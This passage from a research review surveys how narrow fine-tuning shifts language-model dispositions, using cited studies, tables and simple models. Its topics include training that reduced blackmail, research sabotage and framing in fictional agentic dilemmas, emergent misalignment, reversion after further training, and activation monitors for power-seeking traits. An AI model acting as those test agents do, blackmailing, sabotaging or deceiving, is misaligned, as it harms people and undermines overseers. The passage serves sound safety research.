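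If narrow data can move a disposition in a harmful direction, other narrow data might improve it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this at Anthropic with fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. These are some of the results for Claude Sonnet 4:

| Additional training | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
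|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | About 1% or less |

The advice data consisted entirely of conversations in which the user faced the dilemma, yet it worked as well as 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader audit of its behaviour, where training on dilemmas like those in the test hardly improved results. A simple similarity account would predict the opposite. The comparison isn't a strict test of that account, because nobody measured how close each dataset was to the test in the model's activations, and the quality of the answers also mattered a great deal.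 Misaligned actions rose to 19% when the researchers omitted a final step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave).

In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude's earlier safety training had not covered situations where it acts as an agent, so the model behaved like the AI characters in its pretraining data. Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude, which supports this explanation. A model may therefore have a good disposition that does not affect its behaviour in every situation.

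Which variable moves during narrow fine-tuning depends on the model's earlier training as well as on the fine-tuning examples. In other work that Anthropic published in May 2026, researchers first trained models on documents about different sets of intended values, then gave them all the same alignment training. The models ended up with different values.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents devised training methods against ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also helped on a benchmark they had not been tuned for, in long audits and in larger models. This shows transfer to new tests of the same failure, which is a weaker result than a change of character.

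Anthropic's interpretability team is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two assessments are compatible, because *Teaching Claude Why* contains failures of this kind. A few thousand bad answers can spoil a model's behaviour on unrelated questions, but together the two assessments suggest that thousands of good ones may improve behaviour only in the situations they depict. A single variable that data could push equally easily in either direction would not produce this asymmetry. Part of the explanation may be that an assistant already behaves well in ordinary conversation, so its remaining faults lie in situations where its assistant persona is weak.

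### Predictions that differ

| Observation | Shared persona variable | Similarity to training data | Persona-model collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm on prompts unlike the training data | Much the same as on similar ones | Lower | No clear prediction |
| Removing a direction found with another dataset | Reduces harm | Reduces harm only if the datasets are alike | Cannot restore lost distinctions |
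| Answers while playing other characters | Largely unchanged | Depends on how close the prompts are | More extreme and less consistent |

On the first two rows the evidence favours similarity over a single variable that acts equally everywhere. A more modest version of the persona account survives, in which training moves a few persona features and the prompt determines how strongly they affect the answer:

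harm on prompt x ≈ g(x) × z

Here z is the shift in a persona feature, and g(x) is how sensitive prompt x is to that shift. If g is smaller far from the training data, this version also predicts less harm there. Researchers could distinguish it from the similarity account by measuring z on distant prompts. If z rises as much there as on nearby prompts, the model has a shared variable whose effect depends on the situation. If the rise in z fades with distance, fine-tuning has changed only the model's responses to related prompts. The overlap that Zhang and colleagues found between training and test prompts is weak evidence for the second possibility, but they compared whole activation shifts and did not track a persona feature.

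Costa and Vicente suggest an experiment for the third row. Researchers would fine-tune a model on harmful data while also training it to keep its original answers when it plays other characters. If the Assistant still became malicious while the other characters stayed distinct and consistent, a shift of persona would be enough to explain emergent misalignment. If preserving the characters also prevented the misalignment, collapse would look more like a cause than a side effect.

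## How quickly fine-tuning changes a disposition and whether the change lasts

Most experiments on narrow fine-tuning compare a model before and after training. Researchers can also save checkpoints during training and measure misalignment in each to see how quickly it changes. To find out whether the change lasts, they have to train the model further on something else, because the weights stop changing when training stops.

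| Time course | During harmful training | During later training on unrelated data |
|---|---|---|
| Switch between regimes | Little change, then a jump within a few steps | The model stays in the new regime |
| Gradual shift | Steady change from the start | The model stays roughly where it was |
| Elastic return | Change that meets growing resistance | The model quickly returns to its old behaviour |

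### A turn in a rank-one adapter

The best-known evidence for a switch comes from Edward Turner and colleagues (2025), who induced emergent misalignment with a rank-one adapter, the smallest possible. Such an adapter can only add a multiple of one fixed direction to a layer's output, so researchers can follow everything it learns in two vectors. According to *An Emergent Mirage*, Turner and colleagues found a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned regimes. The gradient spiked, and the adapter's direction turned sharply at about the time misaligned answers increased.

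To detect a turn, researchers compare the adapter's vector v at step t with its values five steps earlier and later:

c(t) = cosine similarity between v(t − 5) − v(t) and v(t + 5) − v(t)

The value of c is −1 on a straight path, 0 at a right-angled turn, and 1 at a complete reversal. It also rises when learning pauses, because c averages about 0.5 if v only jitters randomly around a resting point. A peak therefore need not mean that the adapter has started moving in a new direction.

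*An Emergent Mirage* tried to reproduce these signatures in Qwen2.5-14B. The researchers used 6,000 finance questions, each with a risky and a safe answer, and trained the model in three phases (risky, safe, risky, or the reverse). The model became misaligned, but the gradient showed no clear spike except one near step 200 that they considered spurious. The adapter's path turned sharply at about the same step, but the turn did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers or recur in later phases. After that, c oscillated whether the model was getting better or worse.

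This was not an exact replication, because the gradient measurements came from a larger, rank-32 adapter, and the researchers compared the rank-one adapter's turn with the rank-32 adapter's misalignment scores. The results are good evidence that the signatures are not general markers of misalignment, but weaker evidence against the original finding.

The rapid realignment that researchers first observed depended largely on a difference in answer length. Training on just 40 safe examples sharply reduced misalignment, and a second round of risky training did not bring it back, which suggested that the model had returned to a very stable aligned state. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and they could misalign a realigned model again.

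### The order in which traits appear

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code. Only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both of their runs. In one DeepSeek run, misalignment stayed close to that of a secure-code control until step 8 of 40, then rose sharply. By step 8 the model had learned 93% of the coding task, which was also the average across the seven runs that produced misalignment.

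The timing is less certain than this suggests. Schreiber and Goldstein dated the onset of a change by the last checkpoint without a statistically significant difference from the control. A gradual change is too small to be significant at first, so this method dates its onset too late. The onset also varied between runs of the same model, from step 12 to step 24 for Qwen3-235B. Still, Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study by Arnold and Lörch that found a similar order, in which changes in style and persona peaked first and alignment degraded last. Alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total change in behaviour.

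In *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B every two steps during fine-tuning on medical or mathematical data with different degrees of misalignment. Another language model scored its answers from 0 to 100 for hallucination (making up facts) and for malice. On the misaligned medical data, hallucination rose from step 2 and peaked near 95. Malice began to rise at steps 14 to 16 and reached 31 to 47 by step 20. The researchers report that malice lagged hallucination by 18 to 22 checkpoints, or about 40 steps, but the gap between the onsets above is only 12 to 14 steps.

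Hallucination may come first because it is close to the training task. A model trained on wrong medical answers is learning to give wrong answers, so the order would match what Schreiber and Goldstein found with code. On the mathematical data, hallucination rose above 60 while malice stayed near zero, which we would not expect if one variable controlled both traits.

### Thresholds that come from the measure

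A sudden change in behaviour does not require a sudden change inside the model. Language models turn scores into probabilities. Suppose a model can begin its answer in a harmful or a harmless way, and let g be the harmful option's score minus the harmless one's. The probability of a harmful answer is then

p = 1/(1 + e^(−g))

Suppose also that fine-tuning raises g at a constant rate, from −10 to 10 over 100 steps:

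| Step | g | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0.005% |
| 20 | −6 | 0.25% |
| 40 | −2 | 12% |
| 50 | 0 | 50% |
| 60 | 2 | 88% |
| 80 | 6 | 99.75% |

About three-quarters of the change in behaviour happens between steps 40 and 60, although g does not change unusually over that interval. With 400 answers per checkpoint, the number used in *An Emergent Mirage*, we would expect only one harmful answer at step 20. Researchers can partly correct for this by plotting ln(p/(1 − p)), which recovers g. If the plotted value also jumps, the internal change is probably sudden. A judge's cut-off can create a second threshold, for example when only answers with an alignment score below 30 count as misaligned.

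Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning changes a disposition gradually. In most of the cases Zhang and colleagues examined, misalignment rose logarithmically as the training loss fell, without a jump.

An exploratory experiment posted on an internet forum found a similar mismatch between activations and behaviour. Its author fine-tuned two small Llama models on mixtures of good and bad medical advice, then measured how far their activations had moved from those of a model trained only on good advice. With 5% bad advice, the activations moved 28% as far as they did with 100%, and with 10% they moved 45% as far. But language-model judges found substantial misalignment in answers to ordinary open-ended questions only when all the advice was bad. When the questions were chosen to expose misalignment, the judges found it at 50% bad advice.

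This result agrees with OpenAI's finding that the toxic persona feature becomes more active before any misaligned answers appear. However, the distance between activations reflects any difference between two models. Even two models trained only on good advice would differ somewhat, so some of the movement at 5% may be unrelated to harm.

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) calculated directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, before fine-tuning four models. Every 10 steps of fine-tuning, they measured how far the average activation had moved along each direction. A single axis explained 79% of the variance in this movement across runs. It ran mainly towards less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking.

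A monitor trained to predict the rate of misaligned answers from the seven measurements raised an alarm in 20 of 24 dangerous runs by the checkpoint where the actual rate passed 6%. An alarm at that same checkpoint counts as a success, so the figure does not show how often the monitor gave early warning.

The main axis alone does not determine behaviour. Two Llama runs moved equally far along it, but one gave 4% misaligned answers and the other 29%. In Llama and Gemma, training on harmless mathematics moved the activations in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, though less far. Predicting behaviour therefore requires at least one variable in addition to this candidate order parameter.

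### Whether fine-tuned models revert

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed that language models are elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They modelled each dataset as a spring whose stiffness is proportional to the dataset's size. In this model, if pretraining used 1,000 times as much data as alignment, a small amount of further training should disturb the fit to the alignment data about 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data.

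One prediction, called resistance, is that moving a model away from its pretrained behaviour is harder than moving it back. Ji and colleagues saved checkpoints during fine-tuning, then trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers and vice versa. In all 27 comparisons, training loss was lower when later checkpoints were trained on earlier ones' answers. But loss also depends on how predictable the target text is, so the loss may have been lower because the earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable answers.

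The other prediction, rebound, is that more deeply aligned models revert faster. The researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, such as safe answers, and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training started higher and fell faster. Any exponential return would produce this pattern, because a variable twice as far from its resting value moves back twice as fast. More informatively, these models also ended up below the models with less positive training, which a simple return would not explain.

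A real spring returns when we let go of it, whereas negative examples push the model back. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, came closer to letting go by following safety training with ordinary instructions that had nothing to do with safety. The models still became less safe, and did so faster if their safety training had used narrow, repetitive data. In simplified form, their theory gives the change in the share S of aligned answers at each step as

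ΔS = ηS(1 − S)(D + R)

where η is the learning rate, D is the pull of the training data and R is a rebound force that resists moving further from a balanced state. If D + R were constant, S would follow a logistic curve like the one above.

Training on opposing data quickly reversed the disposition in both directions, however long the first stage had lasted. A few training steps on harmless answers removed most emergent misalignment, so a misaligned state can be as fragile as an aligned one. Differences in answer length might explain some of this speed, as they did in *An Emergent Mirage*.

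Whether a change lasts also depends on the trait and the later training. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned misaligned models on labels from methods that make a model's answers more consistent. Two of the methods reduced emergent misalignment in about three-quarters of runs, but every method increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the elasticity theory to individual examples and attributes reversion mainly to examples with large gradients.

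If harmful training continues, suppressing misalignment may only delay it. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) constrained a small set of internal features during fine-tuning. This worked well for one pass through the data, but misalignment returned when training continued.

### Traces that behaviour does not show

A model that has returned to its old behaviour may still differ from one whose behaviour never changed. Huang and colleagues trained models in one direction, reversed the training until their scores were close to the starting level, and then repeated the first kind of training. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the models relearned the behaviour. This held for safety, emergent misalignment and the sentiment of film reviews.

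The alignment score therefore fails the closure test, because models with nearly equal scores went on to behave differently. But matched scores can hide a difference that the test should have removed. In the logistic example, g = −10 and g = −6 both give almost no harmful answers, yet the second model needs a smaller increase in g to start giving them often. The third stage also used the same kind of data as the first, so the models may have relearned familiar material more quickly without keeping any trace of a broader disposition. Using a different harmful dataset in the third stage would help separate these explanations.

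In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) show how a trace of earlier training could survive fine-tuning. They trained small transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the omitted rules in the text they generated, but could interpret those rules in text they were given for far longer.

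In tests with three learning rates η, the time to suppress the deleted rules scaled as 1/η and the time to lose their representations scaled as 1/η². With the optimiser used in these tests, each update moves a weight by roughly η, so a weight travels a distance d in d/η steps if all the updates have the same sign, but takes about (d/η)² steps if their signs are random. For d = 0.01 and η = 0.0001, these times are 100 and 10,000 steps. Updates that consistently have the same sign therefore change the behaviour, while the accumulation of random updates degrades the representations.

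The researchers found a similar gap in a small model trained on English and French. After fine-tuning on English alone, it stopped producing French well before step 100, but its representations of French began to degrade only after that. Retraining on French restored the language immediately if it began before the representations degraded, and worked much less well if it began afterwards. The representations are the slow variable, and they determine how easily the lost behaviour can return. Writing French is not a disposition, though, and larger code models showed the same gap only in limited cases.

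### A test for hysteresis

The people in Kelso's finger experiments showed hysteresis, or dependence on the path taken, when they kept moving in-phase after the pace had fallen. A simple equation with this property is

dz/dt = z − z³ + f

where f is an outside pressure. When f is 0, z can rest at either −1 or 1. If it starts at −1 and f slowly rises, z jumps to the upper state when f passes 0.385. To bring it back down, f has to fall below −0.385.

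Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, tested a method that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers for hysteresis, meaning that earlier training settings still affect a model after the settings change. Some models trained for 200 steps at a pressure setting of 0.01. Others did the same after first training for 200 steps at 0.02. Over five pairs of runs, the average logic score was 0.29 for the first group and −0.12 for the second. But the second group trained for twice as long, and no control group trained for 400 steps at 0.01, so the extra training could explain the difference. The test also mostly measured abilities. Resistance to sycophancy, the closest measure to a disposition, was lower in the second group, but not significantly.

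For emergent misalignment, researchers could raise the share of harmful examples in the training data in stages from 0% to 100%, then lower it again, keeping the total number of examples per stage and the length of the answers constant. At each stage they would train until the rate of misaligned answers stopped changing. If the model were aligned at 30% harmful examples on the way up but misaligned at 30% on the way down, that would be evidence of two regimes.

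Moving too quickly between stages can make a system appear to have two stable regimes when it has only one resting state for each harmful share. Suppose misalignment follows the harmful share with a relaxation time of 50 steps, and the share changes by 0.1 percentage points per step. Misalignment then lags by 5 points both when the share rises and when it falls, so the rising and falling paths differ by 10 points. Halving the speed would halve this gap, but a gap caused by two stable regimes would remain.

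Changing the share of harmful examples very slowly creates a different problem, because the weights drift at random throughout the test. Researchers could estimate the effect of this drift by training control models for the same number of steps with a constant share.
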